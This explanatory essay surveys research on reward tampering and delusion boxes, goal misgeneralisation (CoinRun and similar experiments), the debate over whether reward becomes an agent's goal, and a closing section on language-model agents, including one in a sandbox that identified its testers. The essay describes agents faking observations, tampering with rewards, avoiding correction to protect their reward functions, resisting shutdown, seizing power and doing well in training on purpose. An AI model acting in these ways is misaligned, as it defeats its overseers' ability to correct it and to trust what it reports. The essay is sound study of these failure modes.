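Ring and Orseau asked what happens when an agent can choose all its observations, including its reward. They imagined a delusion box, a device that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the environment, and the other is a small program d that the box runs. If the environment produces the observation e, the agent receives d(e). At first, d leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions work this way, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a high probability P to the box's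 existence.

They compared four agents that look ahead in the same way but have different utility functions:

- The reinforcement-learning agent scores its reward, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If it earns r on average without the box, it switches to the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.6 by playing chess switches by the time P reaches about 71%, and one that earns 0.9 by about 91%.
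- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. If real work would take ten steps and the box can display the right observations in three, a P of just over 1/128 is enough.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to output something easy to predict.
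- The knowledge-seeking agent scores histories more highly the less probable they were beforehand, because improbable observations rule out more hypotheses about the environment. The box's output cannot tell it anything new about the environment behind the box. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, will not use the box consistently.

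All four utility functions depend on what the agent receives, so this dependence alone does not make the box attractive. The first three agents use the box because they can write their own highest-scoring observations, which the knowledge-seeking agent cannot do. However, a knowledge-seeking agent is of little use for a task such as winning at chess. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments rather than full proofs.

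Ring and Orseau's second set-up suggests that an agent that has fixed its own reward at 1 may not be harmless, because it still has a reason to protect its program. In this set-up, the environment contains the agent's program and can change it. Their simple case has only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0. The original agent can always set the box to report 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its program is intact, and it maximises reward by doing whatever best helps it survive. It can still watch for threats, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can let other information through.

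This is the same conclusion Omohundro reached about shutdown, but here it follows from an objective that covers a single number. A narrow domain therefore doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour. The conclusion depends on the same conditions as it did for his chess robot.

### Experiences and the world

If a utility function could score only experiences, an agent would struggle to avoid the delusion box. The view that it can score only experiences has some appeal, because a person's decisions depend on the outside world only through the state of their mind, so it seems that they can compare only the experiences they anticipate. On this view, someone who would die to save others must expect enough satisfaction in their last moments to outweigh the rest of the life they give up.

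*The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this confuses a person's present mind with the future mind they imagine. When a person weighs up a plan, they imagine the futures it could lead to. Each imagined future contains a version of their own mind, other people, and everything else they have thought of. The calculation takes place in the person's present mind, but it can score any part of the imagined future, such as the number of people alive. The standard axioms of expected utility allow the score to depend on the imagined mind or on the world outside it.

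A commenter offered a test case in which your best friend is dying and you can choose between two pills. The first cures him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The second lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered, with occasional hallucinations of pleasant conversations. The commenter expected people to choose the first pill, although the second leads to better experiences.

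Another commenter objected that an agent's only access to the world is through its senses, so it would have to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before scoring it. The functions over world states that an agent can compute would then be a subset of the functions over perceptions. The objection is right about where an agent's information comes from, but the agent also has a record of its actions. If it remembers programming a box to display a win, it has reason to disregard the display. A function of observations and actions can therefore score a faked win differently from a real one, which a function of observations alone cannot do.

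### Utility computed from a model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to give an agent a utility function that takes its model of the world as input. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. This judgement is about the dogs in his mental model, which he has inferred from what he has seen and heard.

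Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the model q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), which favours short models that make the observed history probable. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · U(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent cannot be certain which z is correct, so it averages over them.

One of his examples has an environment with three on/off variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s is on if exactly one of r and v was on before, and off otherwise, except that 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent normally observes s and v, but it also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces both readings with values the agent chooses. It scores 1 at each step if it correctly guesses r, the variable it does not observe.

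With the switch off, the agent can guess r correctly every time, because r always equals the value s had one step earlier, which the agent saw. If it turns the switch on and leaves it on, it has to infer r from its last genuine readings. Its next guess is still certain to be right, the two after that are right 99% of the time, and the one after those about 98%. Over time its accuracy falls towards chance, which is 50%. Using the switch lowers the agent's expected score, so it leaves the switch off.

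The agent avoids false observations only because it needs true ones to guess well. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment. If s always took its more likely value, an agent with an accurate model could calculate r forever from memory and would lose nothing by turning the switch on. He also acknowledges that he illustrates the method with examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

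The method also needs prior assumptions about the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program both the model and a utility function over its states. If they know nothing about it, they cannot define a model-based utility function. The physical world is in between. Designers don't know what model the agent will learn, but they can supply a description for the agent to match to something in that model. In the example with three variables, the description was "the variable that the agent does not observe". A more realistic description might refer to the health of a man called John Smith. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. The agent also needs a separate training objective while it learns the model, because its real utility function cannot be applied until then.

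*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later restatement of the method, points out that the utility function must take the entire history as input because the agent infers its model from all of it. New evidence can therefore change how the agent scores an unchanged situation.

An inaccurate model can lead the agent to score the wrong thing. Hibbard argues in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a reasonable answer for random errors, which tend to make an agent less effective. It is less reassuring for an agent that compares many plans, because the plan with the highest predicted score may be one whose outcome the model mispredicts.

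### Writing the function by hand

Even with a good model, someone has to supply the function that scores the model's states. This is much harder for the diamond-maximising machine than for a chess program.

If the utility function of a diamond-making machine takes observations, its designers must know how a universe full of diamond would look to the machine's sensors. The machine also gets no credit for diamonds it isn't observing, so it may score higher by staring at a pile of them than by leaving to make more. Replacing a camera could change the score even if the number of diamonds stayed the same. If the function instead takes states of the machine's model, unseen diamonds count, but the designers must know in advance how the machine will represent diamond after it has learned far more than they know. The function must also keep working when that representation changes. These difficulties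 suggest that nobody can write a utility function by hand for a complicated real-world goal, and that an agent with such a goal must learn the function from examples.

Nobody has proved that writing the function by hand is impossible, and Hibbard's method partly avoids the problem. Designers need only describe John Smith well enough for the agent to find him in its model, without knowing how the agent will represent him. But the algorithm that matches the description to the model must recognise Smith's health in situations that nobody foresaw. That is most of what a learned utility function would have to do, so the method mostly shifts the difficulty to the matching algorithm.

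Having to learn the function is not necessarily a disadvantage. Chess programs cannot search to the end of most games, so the strongest ones use trained networks to evaluate positions along the way. People can also correct a learned function by training it on more examples. But a planner searches for the highest score, so it can select a plan that the function overrates. Suppose a learned function correctly scores 999 plans, the best of them at 0.7, and mistakenly gives one worthless plan 0.95. The planner picks the worthless plan, although the function scores 99.9% of the plans correctly.

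Even if Omohundro's chess robot learned its utility function, that function could still score real games over a long future, which would give the robot a reason to avoid being unplugged. But designers who rely on learning don't set the function's domain directly, since it depends on their examples and on how the agent generalises from them.

### When the model changes

An agent that keeps learning may replace the model on which its designers defined its utility function. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer calculate the temperature this way, so it cannot score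 its plans.

AIXI never has this problem, because its utility function depends only on its inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. An agent's builders want it to change the world in certain ways. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposed translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. Let U be the utility function on the old model's states, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U under that distribution. De Blanc looked for a φ, and a second map from the old model to the new one, written φ⁻¹, that make the two models behave as similarly as possible. For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result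 there and translating back should give roughly the same answer as predicting it in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. His program adjusted both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It then discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the two inner cells of the old corridor. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell,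 as one would hope.

The goal in this example is unusually easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the goal. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth cell of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. Whether the designers wanted that depends on why they chose the third cell, and neither model includes their reason. De Blanc also described his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors.

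Translation can also widen the domain of an objective. Suppose a chess program's utility function scores only board positions, and the program then acquires a model of the computer it runs on. Translating the function requires a map from states of the computer to positions, like f in the formal picture of a leak. If the map reads the position from certain memory cells, any physical state with a winning pattern in those cells gets a high score, including states that the program produced by overwriting them. Translating the goal in this way would give it an application outside the game. Broersen's claim that a chess program's goal has no such application is true while the program's model contains only the game.

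### Tampering with the reward process

In most reinforcement-learning systems, the reward function is code running on a computer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into tampering with this function and tampering with its input. An agent can tamper with the function directly, by changing the function's code or output. If people train or update the function using feedback, the agent can also tamper with the feedback. In one hypothetical case, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds asks its user a leading question to get the user to say that rocks are better. Tampering with the input changes the information that reaches the function but not the function itself, as the delusion box does.

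One remedy is to score predicted future states with the agent's current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. A standard agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, where S_t is the state and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead. Changing its reward function later would not directly raise this sum, because Θ_k would still score the results.

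In one example, a user wants diamonds, and an honest expert has told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. With each, it can try to gather a diamond, which succeeds 25% of the time, gather a rock, which always succeeds, or ask a fool, who always says that the user wants rocks. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it gathers what the latest answer recommended. Trying twice for a diamond has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while asking the fool and then gathering a rock gives a reward of 1.

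The last column of the table adds an invented option, in which the agent uses its first action to stick a picture of a diamond over its sensor. The sensor then reports a diamond at both remaining steps.

| How the agent scores a plan | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then gather a rock | Cover the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future reward function, sensor readings | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Present reward function, sensor readings | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
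| Present reward function, predicted states | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that scores plans with its present reward function has no reason to ask the fool, because that function still rewards diamonds and the plan produces a rock. The agent still has a reason to cover the sensor, because the present function gives a full score to a false reading. That reason disappears only if the function scores the states that the agent's model predicts instead of sensor readings, which is close to Hibbard's proposal.

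The present reward function may also be wrong, and the agent may then have a reason to protect it. Suppose an agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the agent can gather one rock at each of the next ten steps. After two steps, its user will correct the function to reward diamonds, unless the agent makes a detour to avoid the user. By the present function, the future is worth ten rocks without the correction and two with it. An agent that takes this into account will avoid the user even if the detour means gathering seven fewer rocks. This is Omohundro's argument that a system will try to preserve its utility function.

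Everitt and colleagues describe another design, in which the agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent predicts ten rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to make a detour. In their gridworld, a simulated grid of squares with a similar choice, it lets the user correct it and gathers diamonds. The agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks, while a standard agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds and gathers everything. However, the agent that ignores future changes doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or preserve the user's ability to correct it. It would walk across the squares that reverse its rewards if they were on the shortest route.

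Many agents plan with a learned model that predicts the reward signal. This can encourage tampering, even though it resembles scoring predicted states with the present reward function. If the agent tampers by accident a few times and receives high rewards, an accurate model will learn that tampering leads to high reward. To avoid this, the agent needs to apply the present reward function itself to the states it predicts.

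The guarantees for these designs depend on further assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

A different remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The reward then depends on the user's actual preferences, which the agent never observes directly. If the agent knows that the fool always says "rock", it learns nothing from that answer and gains nothing by asking for it. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot expect to shift them in a direction it chooses, because the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief. It still has a reason to seek information. This is usually desirable, but it could include interrogating the user by force.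 The designers must also tell the agent how feedback relates to preferences, including after tampering. The agent cannot learn this from data, because the data never include the preferences.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this last requirement with a third design. The agent estimates which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. If the safe policy never visits the fool, the fool's answer has no influence. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

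In 2021, Everitt and colleagues judged that existing agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their reward process. Later experiments with language models have called that judgment into question. Their remedies address only this kind of tampering, not other unwanted ways of earning reward. For example, a chess program that uses its current reward function to score the predicted result of the real game has no incentive to rewrite its scoring code, but it still has an incentive to take memory from another program.

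## Why training leaves the domain of a goal undetermined

Most current systems get their goals from training, which favours policies that earn high reward in the situations that come up. Goals with different domains can lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations. A chess program that never had a chance to alter its result file during training could have learned the goal of winning games or the goal of getting wins recorded, and its training results would be the same either way.

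### A box that displays how well the world is going

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent which learns about its goal from observations can never separate a message from what the message is about. Michael Cohen explained the thought experiment behind this claim in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers can measure what they want. The agent has no built-in model of the world and must learn how its actions affect the reward.

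As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent's experience fits at least three hypotheses about what earns reward: a better world, a higher number on the box, or a higher number in the camera's image. The table uses invented numbers to show when their predictions differ.

| Situation | State of the world | Number on the box | Number the camera reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
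| Paper showing "1" in front of the camera | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Display altered to show "1" | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The case in the last row could happen to any real gauge, though not to Cohen's box. In every row, the agent receives the number in the last column as its reward.

Cohen's argument compares the box hypothesis with the camera hypothesis, and it needs six assumptions:

1. Above a certain level of competence, an agent has to form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few runs what each game rewards.
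2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the information is worth the cost.
3. The agent does not begin by treating the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has enough kinds of action available that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

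Under the first three assumptions, the agent takes both hypotheses seriously. Under the second and fourth, it tests them, for example by putting a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. The test had to come out this way because the reward is whatever number the camera reads. From then on, the agent judges its plans by what the camera will read.

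Showing the camera a piece of paper is a poor plan by that standard, because people would object and switch the agent off. Cohen concludes that the best plan is to gain enough power that nobody can interfere. The agent would also keep using resources to make small improvements in security, such as raising its chance of keeping its maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. It would use all the energy it could get for this. People need some of that energy to grow food, and under the last two assumptions they would lose the contest for it.

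A small calculation shows how much depends on the agent's starting beliefs and on how far ahead it looks. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, covering the camera would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is right, and a test costs 0.1 in lost reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p and has N steps left, the test is worthwhile when

p × 0.4 × N > 0.1.

This takes more than 25 steps at p = 1% and more than 250 million at p = one in a billion. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would not run the test in either case.

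Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that winning at chess earns reward is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates a simulated game, and a rational agent would not spend time testing the second. It would also struggle to design a test using only chess moves. Cohen therefore agrees with Broersen about ordinary chess programs, but his reason is this difference in complexity, which could change with the task. An agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work needs little extra complexity to represent the camera hypothesis.

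An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is the number the camera reads whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original one, and Cohen thought it worth investigating whether enough such exceptions could stop an agent from considering the camera hypothesis at all. Designers therefore have some influence over whether the third assumption holds, and over other assumptions too. Cohen has designed an agent that violates the second, and an agent that looks only a short way ahead violates the fourth, because a test uses up much of the time it cares about.

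### Rewards that fit the same record

The ambiguity can arise without cameras. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with identifying two reasons why the behaviour may not determine the reward function.

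First, different reward functions can rank every plan in the same way. Take a simplified recycling robot with two states, battery low and battery high, that can choose which state to be in at the next step. It earns 1 for each step that ends with a high battery, and it discounts future rewards by a factor γ = 0.9 per step. Now let Φ be 1 for a high battery and 0 for a low one, and define a second reward function by

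R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

| Transition | Original reward R | New reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Low to low | 0 | 0 |
| Low to high | 1 | 1.9 |
| High to low | 0 | −1 |
| High to high | 1 | 0.9 |

When the discounted rewards are added up without a time limit, each γΦ(s′) cancels the −Φ(s) of the following step, so the totals under the two functions differ only by −Φ of the starting state. A robot that starts with a low battery, charges it and keeps it charged earns a total of 10 under both functions. The two totals are equal for any plan that starts with a low battery, and the second is lower by exactly 1 for any plan that starts with a high battery. The robot would therefore behave the same way under either function, so its choices could not reveal which one it is maximising, and the ambiguity is harmless.

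The second reason, which matters more for the domain of a goal, is that two reward functions may reward the same behaviour in every recorded situation and different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one function scores the actual charge of the robot's battery and the other scores the reading on its gauge. While the gauge works, the charge and the reading are either both high or both low, and each of these two states gets the same score from both functions. If the gauge sticks on "high" while the battery runs down, the robot is in a third state, which scores 0 under the first function and 1 under the second.

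Bayes' rule shows why more data of the same kind does not help. For a training record D and two goals U₁ and U₂,

P(U₁ | D) / P(U₂ | D) = [P(D | U₁) / P(D | U₂)] × [P(U₁) / P(U₂)].

If both goals make the record equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1. Someone who initially thought the charge was three times as likely to be the goal as the gauge should still think so after a million episodes. In a neural network, the closest thing to these starting odds is inductive bias, the tendency of the network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others.

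Training with a broken gauge would distinguish between the two goals, but which one the new data support depends on where the reward comes from. If the training code reads the gauge, the data support the goal about the gauge. If an engineer measures the charge independently, the data support the goal about the charge, or possibly one about the engineer's measurement. The displayed-number argument applies to an ordinary machine in this way.

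Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, extend the point to machine learning as a whole. They reject what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its training objective. A model can fall short because its network cannot represent the best solution, because the algorithm stops before finding it, or because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. They consider the last problem the most consequential, since it changes the objective itself, and far more models fit a finite sample than are correct everywhere. Their claim that the assumption almost surely fails is weaker than it sounds, because a single misclassified image is enough to falsify the assumption, and a few such errors do not by themselves give an image classifier a different goal.

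### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues showed this ambiguity in trained agents. In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

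An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can make the agent appear to be trying, with mixed success, to get the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for coins collected in passing. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

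When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse in a maze to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

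In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Following colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the agent's preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

In the keys-and-chests experiment, the agent came closer to confusing a thing with its display. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key, and the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

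A trained system may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of a level, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the positions the critic valued.

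These experiments are several years old and used small networks that played simple games, so their failure rates can't be used to predict how often current language-model agents fail. They establish that an agent trained with a correct reward function can behave competently and still pursue an unintended goal. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end are all parts of CoinRun, so the experiments do not show a goal extending beyond a game.

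Cohen regards this kind of failure as a limit on capability. In the Hear This Idea interview, he said that an agent that finds the coin in a new place should try the more plausible goal first and correct itself based on the reward. The CoinRun agents couldn't do this because they were no longer learning when the researchers tested them. An agent that keeps learning from reward could learn whether the reward depends on the coin, but by Cohen's argument it might also discover the camera.

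### Goals that outlast the episode

The domain of a goal also includes a period of time. If training adds up reward over one-hour episodes, a goal about what happens after the episode ends (sometimes called a beyond-episode goal) may fit the training record as well as the more obvious goal about the current hour alone.

Suppose an office agent can complete ten tasks in each one-hour episode, after which its computer resets. An agent whose goal is to complete as many tasks as possible this hour will complete ten. An agent whose goal is to complete as many as possible over the next year will also complete ten, because nothing it sets up now will survive the reset. Training therefore cannot distinguish the two. If the computer did not reset, the second agent might spend part of an hour writing a tool, completing eight tasks in that episode and five extra ones in the next. Training on single-episode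 reward would then favour the first agent, which completed ten. So training removes long-term goals that reduce reward during training, but not those that have never reduced it.

A long-term goal might also lead an agent to score well on purpose. If the agent knew that low reward would change its policy, then by Omohundro's argument about preserving a utility function, it would have a reason to complete ten tasks whenever it was in training. This requires much more than a long-term goal, including an accurate idea of how training works and some way for the agent to recognise when it is in training, neither of which is needed in the office example.

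An explicit time limit does not remove every ambiguity. Cohen considered an agent that maximises reward over the next hour, with a clock that signals the end of the hour. If the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half, so that the signal never came, designers should ask how long it would take to break the clock, not how long it would take to seize power. "The next hour" and "the time until the signal" are the same period only while the clock works. He also pointed out that an agent with a short horizon can still learn over a long time. It can use everything it observed in earlier episodes to predict the effects of its actions while giving no weight to reward in later episodes.

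The period an agent cares about can also have either a fixed end or one that moves. An agent that cares only about the five seconds after noon will stop caring once they have passed. Another agent may always care about the next five seconds, so the end of its period keeps moving forward. In an online discussion with David Krueger, one participant suggested that an agent of the second kind, with an hour's horizon, might build a successor that cared only about the first hour after its creation. Krueger replied that an agent that optimises only its current decision probably has no reason to build a successor, though it might do so incidentally.

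### Whether reward becomes the goal

Cohen assumes that an advanced agent chooses its actions using hypotheses about reward. Alex Turner disputes this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his view, reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward changes a policy but need not become its objective.

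His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later learns that the button produces reward. Its decisions still come from computations about rubbish, because it has never acted for the sake of reward and so training has had no such decisions to strengthen. The robot may also predict that if it pressed the button, this would train it to press the button more and collect less rubbish. A robot that aims to clear up rubbish would then have a reason to leave the button alone.

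Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, because selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Evolution similarly selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. According to Turner, mathematical guarantees that learning converges on the policy with the highest reward do not change this conclusion. They assume a degree of exploration that real agents avoid, because an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

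Turner's point about selection follows the same reasoning as the broken gauge example, with reward as another quantity that fits the training record. It is a good answer to the claim that training must produce a reward optimiser. But it gives no more support to the hope that training produces the goal the designers wanted, since a liking for red objects fits the record just as well.

In a note added to the essay in 2023, Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as the rule that strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that follows it. In these methods, reward changes the policy but is not an input to it. A planner, by contrast, explicitly compares the predicted reward of each option and chooses the highest. Turner accepts that AIXI, which works this way, is a reward maximiser, but considers it a poor guide to real systems. *When is reward ever the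 optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, cites the writer Gwern's contrary view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Language models also complicate Turner's account. They learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a concept of reward and know stories about machines that pursue it. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this in 2022. Training could strengthen computations about reward that are present from the start, and he now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one unprompted.

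Cohen replied to Turner's objection by avoiding the word "reward". An agent that faces one new video game after another needs some observation, such as the score on the screen, from which to learn what counts as success. If it treats the score as evidence about its goal, and can affect the score it sees, then it has the choice that his argument describes. Cohen thinks that saying a chess program believes reward comes from winning means the same as saying it wants to win, but the first wording has the advantage of showing that the program needs a very strong bias towards one hypothesis. He also expected better algorithms to select for reward more effectively than evolution does. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations that had never occurred.

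*Two notions of a goal*, another forum post, resolves part of this disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of "goal". A goal can be a target state that an agent acts to bring about, or a measure of success used to shape the agent through feedback. After training ends, an agent only acts, whereas people act and learn from feedback at the same time. Turner's robot needs no information about reward once it has learned to clear up rubbish. Cohen's video-game player must keep finding out what counts as success, so it has to attend to some signal. Cohen's argument is therefore most persuasive for agents that learn new goals while they work.

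### The convergent rationality thesis

Krueger raised a related question about systems that were never meant to pursue goals. A supervised learner is a program that learns from examples to predict labels, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Some photographs are too blurred to classify, so even the best predictor might reach only 95% accuracy. If the test set contained only cats, a program could score 100% by always answering "cat". A learner that chose its actions to maximise accuracy would therefore change the test data if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners do not seem to do this even when they can.

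His evidence was personal experience and some unpublished work, but the usual training method gives a reason to expect the result. It calculates how a small change to the network would affect errors on the current examples, which it treats as fixed. The learner can still influence later data without aiming to. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes what its users do and so changes the data it learns from next. Researchers can test whether training has made a system favour such influence.

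Krueger used the term "convergent rationality thesis" for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more capable, meaning that they increasingly choose actions for their consequences. Under a strong version of the thesis, a supervised learner with enough capacity and training would eventually start to alter its test data. The thesis matters for an objective's domain because it implies that limits on what an agent considers may not last. Krueger gave the example of a reinforcement-learning agent that can consider only a limited set of hypotheses about the world. If the thesis is right, the agent would tend to enlarge that set, perhaps by using resources in its surroundings and eventually by modifying itself.

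In a modest example of an agent using its surroundings in this way, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot with a network that had no memory, and they believed that in some cases the robot stored information in the position of its arms. This made up for the network's lack of memory but did not give the robot a wider goal.

The thesis draws on Omohundro's argument that a capable agent will correct its own flaws. One participant in the discussion imagined an agent that is fully rational except that its designers made it permanently believe 51 is prime. If it built a successor, it would have no reason to build in the same belief, since it would expect any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The flaw would disappear after one generation. The example assumes an agent that already plans, builds successors and is rational in nearly everything else, so it is weak evidence about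 supervised learners.

Krueger himself suspected that the strong version is false. He compared a self-improving agent to someone who counts up by ones and never reaches infinity. Some levels of rationality may be out of reach for an agent that did not start there. He added that rationality looks largely like a design choice from a machine learning perspective, because designers can build agents with short horizons or fixed errors in their models of the world. But he allowed that random changes combined with selection might carry a system across boundaries that it would never cross by improving itself.

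Rohin Shah thought the more important pressure comes from people, because building goal-directed agents is the main way they know to get AI systems to do what they want. Useful systems without goals are also possible, such as Google Maps. Krueger agreed that these incentives are the larger source of risk but wanted to keep them separate from his thesis, which concerns systems whose builders did not intend to make goal-directed agents. Another participant argued that even a 1% chance that the thesis is true has most of the same practical implications as certainty would, so a safety plan that relies on its being false needs strong evidence. Krueger replied that researchers should aim to reduce risk as fast as possible and need not insist on near-certainty. On that view, restricting what an agent can consider may be worthwhile even if nobody can prove that the restriction will hold.

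## Language-model agents that acted outside their assigned tasks

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. In an agent built on such a model, the model writes commands, software runs each one on a computer, and the result goes back to the model as more text. An agent fixing a program may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

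A language-model agent has a much wider world model and physical reach than a chess engine. The text it learned from covers operating systems, websites, tests and the ways people score tests, so the model can represent all of these. Its commands can change files and, if the network allows it, contact other machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. In April 2026, AISI reported that the agent had identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. Some models also reason in writing about how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers in a section on "verbalized metagaming".

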